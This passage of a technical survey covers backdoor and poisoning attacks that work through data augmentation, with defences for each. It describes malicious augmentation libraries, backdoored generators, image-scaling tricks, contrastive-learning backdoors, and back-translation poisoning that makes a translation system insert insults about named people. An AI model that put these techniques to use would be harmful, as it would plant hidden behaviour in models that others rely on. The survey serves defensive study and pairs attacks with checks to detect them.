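The calculation also understates $\varepsilon$, because the summed pixel differences between two CIFAR-10 images can reach 3,072. Allowing for this raises $\varepsilon$ from 211 to over 600 million. The paper's claim that mixing $k$ images makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than noise alone also fails at these settings. Its formula for the classical method, which adds noise once to each image, gives $\varepsilon = 1/\sigma$, or about 16, a much stronger guarantee than 211.

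Borgnia and colleagues found that the theory predicted the effect of wider mixtures and more noise surprisingly well against an adaptive version of Witches' Brew. Combining MaxUp with Laplace noise of scale 16/255 stopped the attack completely in their tests. However, the theorem doesn't cover MaxUp, and MaxUp alone lowered clean accuracy by six points. DP-InstaHide is therefore a promising empirical defence, but its guarantee is too weak to matter at practical noise levels.

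### Unlearnable examples

Some people alter images to stop others from training on them. A photographer might add faint noise to pictures before putting them online, so that a company that collects them without permission can't train a useful classifier. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced a method that chooses the noise to make the training loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

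If the noise already makes the loss small, training does little to teach the network what the picture shows. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) explains the effect as shortcut learning. It reports that adding only artificial patterns that a linear classifier could separate by class was enough to make the attack work. A network that relies on such patterns performs badly on ordinary photographs, which don't have them.

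Augmentation is the attack here, because it can remove the photographer's protection. *Unlearnable Examples* tested Cutout, mixup, CutMix and an automatically selected set of transformations. These methods partly undid noise that differed from image to image, but worked much less well against noise that was the same for a whole class. This resembles the patch backdoor, where a pattern shared by a whole class also survived mixup. Adversarial training on the protected CIFAR-10 images was more effective, reaching about 85% accuracy, compared with 94.95% for ordinary training on clean images.

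Two later methods use transformations chosen for this purpose. Image Shortcut Squeezing, which Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed in 2023, compresses the pictures before training. Compression discards faint detail, which may include the protective noise. UEraser, which Qin, Gao and colleagues proposed the same year, uses adversarial augmentation and a small selection of strong transformations. *DiffUE* (2026) describes UEraser as combining augmentation with adversarial training.

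Choosing transformations that raise the loss makes sense here for the same reason as in MaxUp. The loss is low while the shortcut is intact and rises when a transformation destroys the shortcut, so training on high-loss copies forces the network to learn from the picture itself.

*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) criticises UEraser for its small, handpicked set of transformations and uses gradients to search for augmentations instead. Another approach is purification. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) removes the noise with a diffusion model, trained for CIFAR-10 on 10,000 newly collected, unprotected images, and this method clearly beat four common augmentations.

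People who want to protect their images have adapted too. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) optimises the noise against a network in adversarial training, so that the loss stays low even after an attack on the image. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this method and a similar one work only if the perturbation budget in adversarial training is less than half that of the protective noise. The 2026 paper proposes new noise and reports the best protection so far against adversarial training. It also tests the noise against Cutout, CutMix and mixup.

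A photographer is at a disadvantage because they can't change the noise in their pictures once the pictures are online, while anyone with a copy can wait for a better way to remove it.

### DeepSweep

All the defences so far change how a network trains. Someone who downloads a finished network with a backdoor needs a way to repair it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DEEPSWEEP*, use augmentation both to repair the network and to disturb triggers in its inputs:

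1. Repair. They transform 10,000 clean images and train the infected network on them for five epochs, which shifts its decision boundaries.
2. Filter. They apply a lighter set of transformations to every input before the repaired network classifies it.

They chose the transformations by testing 71 candidates against three backdoor attacks. They discarded any that reduced accuracy on clean images below 70% for any of the three networks, then kept the six that most reduced attack success. Repair uses all six: a lens-like distortion, a random shrinking and padding, a random combination of shifts, rotation and scaling, and three median filters, which smooth an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Filtering uses two of the median filters and the combination of shifts, rotation and scaling.

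No single transformation was enough to stop the attacks on an unrepaired network. The best one reduced average attack success from 98.8% to 58.3%. It cut success to 25% for a small visible trigger, but a watermark across the whole image still worked 87% of the time. On the network backdoored with the watermark, it also lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 74%. Applying all six transformations to the inputs didn't stop the watermark or a faint invisible trigger.

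Combining repair with filtering worked better. Qiu and colleagues report very low success rates for the three attacks and an acceptable loss of accuracy. They also report that the same transformations work against five attacks they had not used in the search, although most were variants of familiar designs. They exclude triggers that are natural parts of a scene, such as a particular pair of glasses.

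The method also needs many clean images. The 10,000 clean images are a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and PubFig, one of the other datasets, has only 11,070 training images. An owner with that many clean images could often train a new network instead.

An attacker can also design a trigger to survive a known transformation. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that compressing images disables earlier invisible triggers. It also presents a backdoor designed around compression, whose trigger survived a second round of JPEG compression much better than an earlier invisible trigger. Its survival depended on the strength of the second compression and on which parts of the image the attacker had preserved in the first. Compression is not one of DeepSweep's six chosen transformations, so this result doesn't break DeepSweep, but it is a reason to distrust any fixed filter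 that the attacker can study in advance.

### A null result on brain signals

Results from images may not carry over to other kinds of data. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals recorded on the scalp into commands. They added a faint repeating pulse to 5% of the training recordings and relabelled those recordings as the attacker's class. They then tested four augmentations (added noise, rescaling, frequency shifts and weakened channels) on four datasets and three types of network.

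In general, augmentation had no significant defensive effect in these experiments. On one dataset, EEGNet gave the attacker's answer 83.2% of the time without augmentation and 77.2% to 81.6% with it. For a smaller network on the same data, augmentation raised the attack's success rate from 31.8% to between 44.4% and 56.8%. The main exception was frequency shifting with a deeper network, which lowered the success rate from 79.0% to 48.6% on one dataset and from 61.6% to 34.4% on another, but made little difference on the other two datasets.

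How Jiang and colleagues used augmentation probably matters as much as the type of data. They added the transformed recordings to the training set but kept the poisoned originals, so every network still trained on intact triggers. None of the four augmentations mixed recordings from different classes. The experiment is good evidence that adding augmented copies doesn't dilute a backdoor enough to remove it, but it doesn't test whether CutMix or MaxUp would work on brain signals.

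## Backdoors planted in augmentation code

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the stored dataset by changing the code that augments it. In published tests, malicious augmentation code made image classifiers assign the attacker's chosen label to almost every image containing the trigger, sometimes with no clear loss of accuracy on clean images. The simplest version changes labels during augmentation, which a basic comparison with the stored labels would reveal. Other versions leave the labels alone, so detecting them requires different checks.

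### Why inspecting the dataset finds nothing

Even when a downloaded dataset is clean, a malicious third-party augmentation library can return poisoned examples instead of correctly transformed ones. The poisoned images exist only in memory, so searching the files on disk for odd patches or wrong labels finds nothing.

Rance and colleagues limit their attacker to what an ordinary augmentation routine can do. The malicious code receives training examples but has no access to the model. One of their three attacks also returns changed labels, and another has to store information between batches. Popular frameworks usually allow both, because they implement augmentation as a wrapper around the dataset, which handles labels and can store arbitrary data.

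According to *Flareon* (2022), which presents another attack of this kind, an attacker could get the code into a project by disguising it as a useful new feature, committing it with stolen credentials, or publishing a package under a name that resembles a popular one. Another way is dependency confusion, in which the attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's internal one and the company's software installs the wrong copy. Both papers test what malicious code can do once it is in place, but not how hard it is to get it there.

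### An ordinary transform as the trigger

Rance and colleagues use a transformation of the whole image as the trigger, such as a 45-degree rotation, instead of a small pattern. The malicious code rotates a random share of the images in each batch, changes their labels to class 0, and returns the other images unchanged. The network learns to assign any image rotated by 45 degrees to class 0, so the attacker only has to rotate an image to activate the backdoor.

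The table shows results as percentages. Trigger accuracy is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to class 0.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, trigger | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.43 | 10.08 | 78.13 | 2.33 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 94.66 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 94.37 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
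| Colour inversion | 94.05 | 98.96 | 77.54 | 95.91 |
| Vertical flip | 92.46 | 98.73 | 74.97 | 91.94 |
| CutMix with an image of class 0 | 94.43 | 99.34 | 77.44 | 99.33 |
| CutMix with an image of another class | 94.56 | 99.48 | 77.49 | 99.23 |

No trigger except the vertical flip lowers clean accuracy by more than 0.7 points. The small gain with rotation is probably due to chance. An engineer who checks only clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

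Some of these triggers could be discovered in ordinary use. Photographs are often out of focus, so a network with the blur backdoor might assign many ordinary blurred pictures to class 0. A routine test on corrupted images could expose this error. Few users would submit colour-inverted pictures by accident, so an inversion trigger is less likely to be noticed in use.

Rance and colleagues argue that augmentation is a weaker defence here than against patch backdoors, because a later transformation would not undo the rotation. They trained their CIFAR networks with random horizontal flips and shifts, and the backdoor still worked, but they did not test the claim against stronger augmentation. The claim seems plausible for CutMix, which weakens a patch backdoor because most pasted regions don't contain the patch, whereas any region cut from a rotated picture is still rotated. It is more doubtful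 if the engineer's own pipeline includes random rotations, which would produce pictures tilted by about 45 degrees with their correct labels. The network could then no longer treat the tilt as a reliable sign of class 0.

To catch this attack, the engineer can compare each label before and after augmentation, since flips, rotations and blurs should never change a label. Rance and colleagues point out that this comparison is less useful for CutMix, which normally changes labels. But standard CutMix mixes the labels in proportion to the area of each image, so the engineer can recompute each label from the position of the pasted rectangle. The malicious version's label of 1.0 for class 0 would not match the recomputed label.

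Both the images and the labels need checking. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels of some training examples, and that the attack is even stronger with soft labels. Mixup and CutMix normally return soft labels, so malicious code could presumably hide such changes among them.

### A backdoor in a generator's weights

An engineer who reads the code carefully can still miss a backdoor in a neural network's parameters. Rance and colleagues demonstrate this with DAGAN, a generator that turns a real image and random noise into a new image of the same class.

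They trained a modified DAGAN on handwritten digits. Given a picture of a 1, it sometimes produces another 1, as it should, and sometimes produces a 0 with a trigger pattern. The augmentation code passes on the original label in both cases, so the classifier trains on triggered zeros labelled 1. Later, the attacker adds the pattern to a 0 and the classifier reads it as a 1. (The paper's formula has the two digits the other way round.)

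Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the code never changes a label. But a person looking at the generated pictures would see zeros labelled 1, so the attack is clean-label only in a narrow sense.

The table shows results, as percentages, for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a 50-class version of Omniglot (handwritten characters). The first column gives the share of pictures generated for the target class that were meant to contain the trigger.

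| Triggered share | MNIST, clean | MNIST, trigger | Omniglot, clean | Omniglot, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 | 0.00 | 84.14 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 75.91 | 38.60 | 53.10 | 73.33 |
| 50 | 83.30 | 99.65 | 29.66 | 53.33 |
| 75 | 60.33 | 85.12 | 26.21 | 100.00 |

The best MNIST result comes with a 16-point loss of clean accuracy, which anyone would notice because a small network normally gets more than 99% right on that dataset. The Omniglot losses are worse, and the trigger figures there probably come from very few images, since they are all multiples of one fifteenth.

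The backdoor may not cause all of the loss. The comparison network apparently trained without generated images, and the table has no results for a DAGAN without the backdoor. Rance and colleagues suspect that the task is hard for the generator, which has to recognise the class of its input and then generate an image of a different class from scratch. A generator that takes the class as an input, as many newer ones do, would not need the recognition step.

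Newer work studies diffusion models, which produce much better images. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) examines how publicly released diffusion models could supply poisoned training data. In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) warn that one infected generator could spread a backdoor to many classifiers. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they infect Stable Diffusion and then train classifiers on its images together with only 8% of the real ones. This set-up is closer to current practice than DAGAN, since researchers already share generators and large sets of generated images.

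The generated pictures can reveal an infected generator, but reviewing the source code won't. An engineer can train a classifier on real images only and use it to label a sample of the generated ones. In the DAGAN attack, such a classifier would probably label many of the supposed 1s as 0s. Some groups filter out low-scoring generated images, which might also remove these mislabelled pictures. Neither method would catch a generator that adds a trigger only to pictures with correct labels. If there are enough real images, the engineer can train a second classifier without the generator as a safe replacement.

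### Data-ordering attacks

Rance and colleagues' least visible attack uses clean images with correct labels. It adapts an idea from *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), which showed that an attacker can harm a model, or plant a backdoor in it, by controlling only which genuine examples it trains on and when.

The order of the data matters because each training step changes the parameters at which the program computes the next gradient. Take two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting parameters $\theta$, second-derivative matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a learning rate $\eta$. Training on batch 1 and then batch 2 gives approximately

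$$\theta - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\eta^2 H_1\, g_2$. Random shuffling keeps these small differences from pushing consistently in one direction, but an attacker can choose an order in which they do. Shumailov and colleagues cut the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 30% by sorting examples by loss and regrouping them into new batches.

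Planting a backdoor takes more control than this, because the attacker has to choose which examples go into a batch. The parameters move according to the average gradient of the batch, and very different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has two parameters and a poisoned batch would produce the average gradient $(2, -1)$. If one clean image has the gradient $(3, 1)$ and another has $(1, -3)$, a batch of those two also averages $(2, -1)$, so training on it changes the model exactly as the poisoned batch would.

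Shumailov and colleagues build a poisoned batch but never train on it. They draw 300 random batches of clean images and pick the one whose gradient is closest to the poisoned batch's gradient. An attacker who can't access the victim's model trains a surrogate, a separate model that learns from the same batches, and uses its gradients instead.

They tested the method on a VGG16 network that had trained on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. With a flag-like trigger, an attacker with access to the model reached 91% trigger accuracy at best, and an attacker with only a surrogate reached 68%. The standard deviations across target classes were 13 and 19 points. Ordinary poisoned data gave more than 99%. The flag-like trigger was conspicuous, altering about 30% of the image. A trigger of nine white lines reached only 34% with access to the model and 18% with a surrogate, compared with about 11% for an unattacked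 network.

### AugMix with chosen parameters

Picking from 300 random batches is a crude search. Rance and colleagues replace it with AugMix, which blends several transformed versions of an image using random weights. A small change to a weight changes the blended image smoothly, so the attacker can compute how it would affect the gradient and adjust all the weights together. The malicious code works like this:

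1. Train a surrogate on the same batches as the victim's model.
2. Build a poisoned copy of the current batch and compute its gradient $g_{\text{poison}}$ on the surrogate.
3. Choose the AugMix weights $w$ and $m$ for the clean images to minimise
$$\big\lVert g_{\text{poison}} - g_{\text{AugMix}}(w, m) \big\rVert^p$$
4. After 200 rounds of adjustment, return the blended clean images with their correct labels.

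Here $w$ contains the weights of the transformed versions, $m$ is the share of the original image, and $p$ sets how strongly large differences count. Rance and colleagues use 20 chains of transformations per image instead of the usual three. A batch of 128 images therefore has almost 2,700 adjustable numbers, four times as many as a batch of 32. This probably explains why the attack works better on larger batches, as the CIFAR-10 results show:

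| Batch size | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Clean accuracy, attack (%) | Trigger accuracy, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.07 | 79.73 | 84.73 |
| 64 | 83.96 | 79.53 | 89.88 |
| 128 | 83.83 | 79.10 | 95.77 |

The best trigger accuracy is almost five points above the best data-ordering result. This isn't strong evidence that the new attack is better in general, because the lead is smaller than the variation between target classes in the earlier experiments, and the networks differ. Better evidence is that the AugMix batches' gradients came closer to the target than the reordered batches' gradients did.

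The test conditions favour the attacker. The surrogate and the victim's model were both ResNet-50s, whereas an attacker publishing a library would have to guess the victim's architecture. The networks had trained for only ten epochs, and the ten malicious batches came at the end, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive further training. Clean accuracy fell by more than four points, though an engineer who had never trained the same network with untampered code might not notice.

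The malicious code would also be hard to overlook. Training the surrogate roughly doubles the computation, and each malicious batch needs 200 more rounds. A reviewer would question a second classifier inside an AugMix function. Rance and colleagues suggest hiding the attack in an augmentation method that already runs an optimisation. AROID is one such method, as it trains a policy network alongside the classifier.

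Inspecting individual images cannot reveal this attack, because unmodified AugMix could have produced any of them. As a group, however, the mixing weights should follow the distribution that the method specifies, so an engineer could log them and run a statistical test. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 128, only about one batch in 400 was malicious, so averages over the whole run would barely change. Testing each batch separately at the usual 5% significance level would raise almost 200 false alarms among the roughly 3,900 clean batches.

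Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in training comes from. For AugMix, the engineer could choose and save the random seed (the number from which a program derives all its random draws), then later recompute the mixing weights with trusted code. Any difference from the weights used in training would be suspicious, so no statistical test would be needed. Malicious code might make many genuine random draws and return the one most useful to the attack, but those weights would also differ from the recomputed ones. This approach probably wouldn't work well, because Rance and colleagues found that random sampling brought no significant improvement in the AugMix attack.

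### A warp that depends on the label

*Flareon* avoids many of these weaknesses. Its attack needs no surrogate, changes no labels and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. At the start of training, the malicious code generates a random warp for each class, which moves each pixel no further than the neighbouring pixels. After the ordinary augmentation runs, the code applies each class's warp to images of that class, such as the truck warp to images of trucks. By default, it warps 80% of the images in each batch.

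The network learns that each warp predicts a class. At test time, the attacker can apply the truck warp to any picture to get the answer "truck", or the deer warp to get "deer". This attack is more flexible than most backdoors, which have one target class or a fixed pairing of classes.

Augmentation helps the attacker here. Strong transformations make the real content of a picture harder to learn, while the warp stays easy, so the network has more reason to rely on it. The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 support this explanation:

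| Augmentation | Clean accuracy without the warp (%) | Clean accuracy with the warp (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.26 | 78.23 | 65.91 |
| RandAugment | 96.14 | 95.35 | 94.12 |
| AutoAugment | 96.05 | 95.16 | 97.01 |

With either kind of augmentation, the attack lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The trade-off is less favourable on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With the default settings, the attack succeeded 74.23% of the time there. Warping 90% of the images raised the success rate to 96.57% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.84% to 55.06%.

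*Flareon* also tested three defences that examine a finished model or its inputs. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model, did not detect the random warps. The backdoor also survived fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and evaded STRIP, which blends other images into an input and looks for unusual changes in the predictions. An optional version of the attack adjusts the warps during training to make them smaller. It nearly halved their size on CIFAR-10 and still had a 94.31% success rate, but Neural Cleanse rated those models as more suspicious.

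An ordinary flip, crop or colour change should not depend on the label, so an engineer can check for the backdoor by running the same image through the code twice with the same random seed, once labelled "truck" and once labelled "deer". Clean code returns identical images. The malicious code would usually warp the image differently for each label, and a few dozen repeats would cover the cases in which it applies no warp. This check is better than comparing labels before and after augmentation, which would find nothing wrong.

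Better still, the engineer can withhold the labels from the library. Without them, the library can't choose a warp by class unless it classifies the images itself, which would take extra computation. This works even for Mixup and CutMix, since the library can return the blending proportions and the engineer's own code can mix the labels.

### Image-scaling attacks

Image-resizing code can let an attacker plant a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with the code. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 320 by 320 pixels to 32 by 32 by keeping one pixel from every 10-by-10 block. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, 1% of the total, can control what the small picture shows. The full-size file might look like an ordinary truck labelled "truck" and shrink to a deer with a trigger patch. The network would then train on the deer with the label "truck", while a reviewer who opened the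 file would see nothing wrong.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, studied these attacks and how to prevent them. One defence is to shrink the picture by averaging all 100 pixels in each block. Changing one pixel from black to white then shifts the average by only 2.55 of the 255 brightness steps, far too little to turn a picture of a truck into one of a deer. Another defence is to take the pixels that the program would keep and, before shrinking the picture, replace them with values estimated from their neighbours.

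In an image-scaling attack, the attacker has to alter the stored image files, though they still look clean at full size. A defender can check for this by inspecting the images at the size the network receives. Rance and colleagues mention image scaling among earlier ways to plant a backdoor through preprocessing, and note that some attacks of this type also need changes to the dataset after the preprocessing step.

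### Augmentation operations as triggers in graphs

Augmentation operations can also serve as triggers when the attacker has no access to the code. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. (This is a different group from the two Wang groups in earlier sections.) Older attacks insert a fixed group of nodes, which can stand out. The new triggers imitate common graph augmentations. One adds and removes connections based on how similar the nodes are, another mostly removes connections between nodes with few links, and a third blanks out features that matter little to the prediction.

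The attacker applies one of these operations to 10% of the training graphs and changes their labels to the target class. Wang and colleagues choose the graphs by repeatedly training a surrogate model and favouring graphs that it learns and then forgets, since these seem to influence the backdoor most. With the similarity trigger, this selection raised attack success by several points over random choice in most tests.

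Removing connections gave attack success rates of 96% to 98% on three two-class datasets and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On ENZYMES, which has six classes and only 600 graphs, the success rate was 80%. Random edits to the connections worked much less well, with success rates of 51% to 78%, so the trigger has to follow a consistent rule that the network can learn.

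These figures overstate how much the backdoor achieves. The unpoisoned networks already misclassified 23% to 29% of the two-class test graphs, and deleting connections could cause more errors even without a backdoor. The results don't include the trigger's success rate against an unpoisoned network, which would show how much the backdoor adds.

This attack edits stored graphs and their labels, so inspecting the dataset can reveal it. *Stealthy Yet Effective* describes changed labels as one of two features that make poisoned graphs easy for anomaly detectors to find. If an attacker moved the same operations into a malicious augmentation library, inspecting the stored dataset would reveal nothing, and the engineer would again have to compare labels before and after augmentation.

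### Matching the checks to the attacks

Rance and colleagues recommend checking the source code and output of external augmentation libraries. The table pairs each attack with the checks most likely to reveal it. The pairings follow from how the attacks work, but no study has tested them all together.

| Attack | What gives it away | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transform as the trigger | Labels that change without a reason | Compare labels before and after augmentation |
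| Generator with a backdoor | Pictures that don't match their labels | Label a sample with a classifier trained on real images |
| AugMix with chosen parameters | A surrogate in the code, weights that don't match the seed | Review the code and recompute the weights |
| Warp that depends on the label | Different pictures for different labels | Repeat the augmentation with the same seed and another label |
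| Image scaling | Small pictures that differ from the full-size ones | Inspect pictures after resizing |
| Graph operations as triggers | Altered graphs with changed labels | Inspect the stored dataset |

Code review could expose every attack that puts malicious instructions in the library, but a review applies only to the version reviewed. Engineers therefore pin the library, fixing its exact version and verifying a digital fingerprint of its files at every installation. Pinning stops an attacker with stolen credentials from using a later update to add malicious code. It doesn't protect against a pinned version that was already malicious or a generator that was released with a backdoor.

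Checks on the library's output should use batches from the actual training run. The AugMix attack left the first ten epochs clean, so a short test before training would have missed it. Logging every image takes too much storage for a large dataset, but the engineer can save the random seeds and reproduce any batch later with trusted code.

If doubts remain, the engineer can retrain with an augmentation routine written in-house or taken from a source they trust. If the malicious library was the only source of the poison, the retrained model has no backdoor, even if nobody ever finds the trigger. Comparing the two models may also expose the backdoor. For instance, the original might assign every rotated picture to class 0 while the retrained model does not. The comparison works only if someone tries the right trigger, and few people would think of a particular random warp.

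## Poisoned data that augmentation copies or spreads

Augmentation can turn a few bad inputs into effective poison even when the attacker hasn't tampered with the augmentation library or generator. In published tests, about a thousand doctored sentences among ten million training pairs could make a translation system produce insults about a named person, and 650 doctored images planted a backdoor in networks that learn without labels. A language model trained on another model's output can also pick up that model's poison or preferences, although most ordinary poison doesn't carry over.

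### How copying changes the share of poison

Suppose that $m$ of $n$ training items contain poison. Augmentation makes $k_p$ versions of each poisoned item and an average of $k_c$ versions of each clean one, and a fraction $r$ of the poisoned versions still carry the poison. The share of poison after augmentation is

$$\frac{r\,k_p\,m}{k_p\,m + k_c\,(n-m)}$$

If every item gets the same number of versions, that number cancels out and the share is $r\,m/n$. With ten versions each, 100 poisoned items among 100,000 become at most 1,000 among a million. The share stays at 0.1%, or falls if augmentation destroys some of the poison.

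The poisoned share can rise if poisoned items get more versions than clean ones. Suppose an engineer makes ten versions of each item in a rare class and leaves the other classes alone. If the class has 1,000 items, including all 100 poisoned ones, the new dataset has 1,000 poisoned items among 109,000, or 0.92%. A quality filter that discards clean versions more often than poisoned ones would also raise the share.

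These counts are based on the assumption that a poisoned version does the same harm as its source. Augmentation can also make the poison more harmful, as it does in back-translation.

### Back-translation

A German-to-English translation system learns from pairs of sentences. Untranslated English text is far more plentiful than translated pairs, so engineers use a method called back-translation, in which a second system translates English sentences into German and the resulting pairs are added to the training set.

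In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked this process through the English text alone. An attacker might publish sentences containing "dopey Albert Einstein", which the engineer then collects from the web. If the second system translates "dopey" correctly, the pair is accurate and does little harm. But translation systems sometimes drop words. If this one drops "dopey", the German sentence contains the name without it, and the final system learns to add "dopey" when it translates the name.

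Wang and colleagues compared two attacks. One adds doctored sentences without checking them, and the other keeps only sentences from which a translation system drops the added word. In the smaller experiment, the training set had 200,000 real pairs and about as many back-translated ones. The attacker supplied 1,024 sentences, about 0.26% of the total. The table shows the percentage of test translations that contained the attacker's word.

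| Attacker's phrase | Unchecked sentences | Checked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| dopey Albert Einstein | 68.8 | 50.4 |
| madman Van Gogh | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| wholesome cigarette | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| flat earth | 2.6 | 40.1 |

Checking helped most with "flat earth". Both words are common in the real data, so the system had many correct examples to learn from. Checking also mattered in the larger experiment, which used five million real pairs and five million back-translated ones. With 1,024 unchecked sentences, the system put "dopey" before Einstein's name only 0.7% of the time, while the checked attack was highly effective. The attack did not reduce general translation quality. The poisoned system scored 33.5 on BLEU, which compares translations with human ones, and a clean system scored 33.1.

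The attacker doesn't need access to the engineer's back-translation system, because checking the sentences with a commercial translator worked nearly as well. Poisoning translation pairs directly takes fewer examples. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) reports at least 65% success with 32 poisoned pairs among 200,000. However, planting untranslated text on the web is probably easier than getting false translations into a collection of pairs.

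### Backdoors in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The program makes two augmented versions, or views, of each image, and the network learns to give them similar features (the numbers it computes to describe an image). For a view $x$, its partner $x^+$ and views $x^-$ of other images, a common loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau\big) + \sum_{x^-}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau\big)}$$

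where $f$ computes the features and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when the partners' features are similar and those of other images are different. The engineer then trains a small classifier on the features, which takes relatively few labelled images.

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, pasted a small patch on half of the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained networks by several methods, then trained a classifier for each on clean labelled images. Finally, they pasted the patch on the test images and counted how many of the 4,950 from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class. These are averages over ten combinations of class and patch:

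| Training method | Compares two views | Errors, clean network | Errors, poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Yes | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Yes | 13 | 830 |
| Masked autoencoder | No | 13 | 82 |
| Jigsaw | No | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | No | 49 | 63 |

The attack succeeded on 9% to 29% of these images with the methods that compare views, and on less than 2% with the others. Jigsaw and RotNet are poor alternatives because their clean accuracy was only about 20%. The masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, reached about 64%. But Saha and colleagues retrained its whole network on labelled data, which may also have weakened the backdoor.

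The trigger has to survive augmentation in both views. When Saha and colleagues allowed the trigger in only one view, MoCo v2's errors fell from 461 to 52.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain how the trigger becomes associated with the class. (This is not the Li who worked on AROID.) In their simplified model, the features of a poisoned image are a weighted mixture of the features of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The similarity between two poisoned views is then

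$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

Training raises this sum, including the last part, which measures the similarity between the trigger and the image. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the clean-image term has a weight of 0.49, the trigger term 0.09 and the two mixed terms 0.21 each. All the poisoned images come from one class, so training moves the trigger's features towards that class.

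The CTRL attack uses a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, so a random crop still contains it. The table compares it with a randomly placed patch like the one Saha and colleagues used. Both attacks poisoned 1% of the images, and the ranges shown cover three training methods.

| Dataset | Patch, attack success (%) | CTRL, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33–53 | 62–85 |
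| CIFAR-100 | 4–6 | 42–84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 6–10 | 20–39 |

The paper's introduction claims at least 99% on CIFAR-10, well above any result in this comparison. A patch fixed in one corner did no better than chance, probably because cropping often removed it from at least one view. In supervised training, though, a corner pattern almost always worked despite random crops.

Augmentation also blocks some triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that many invisible triggers that work in supervised training fail in self-supervised training because they resemble the changes that augmentation makes, and the network learns to ignore those changes. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) likewise reports limited success for triggers not optimised for contrastive learning.

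Attacks on networks that match images with captions can work with much smaller shares of poison. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained such networks on three million captioned images. Poisoning 300 of them (0.01%) planted a backdoor that worked half the time. Poisoning three images made the network misclassify one chosen image as the attacker's class 40% of the time. The captions replace the second augmented view, so these results concern contrastive learning more than augmentation. They also suggest that the share of poison is a poor measure of risk in large datasets. Saha and colleagues' attack had almost no effect at 0.05%, but that was only about 65 images in their dataset.

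### Why supervised defences can fail here

Many defences for supervised training identify poisoned examples by looking for those the network learns unusually quickly. A trigger is easy to learn, so the loss on poisoned images falls first. Other defences look for separate clusters in the network's features, because poisoned images often cluster apart from clean images of the target class even though they share a label.

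A faster-falling loss and a separate cluster of features are not reliable signs of poisoned images in contrastive learning. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, measured both on three image datasets. The loss fell at about the same rate on poisoned and clean images, and the features of poisoned images overlapped heavily with those of the target class. The backdoor works through this overlap, so a defence that searches for separate clusters is unlikely to detect the poisoned images.

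CutMix protects against patch backdoors mainly because it mixes labels. Contrastive training has no labels to mix, so there is no reason to expect the same protection there. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) concludes that defences need to examine features as well as labels.

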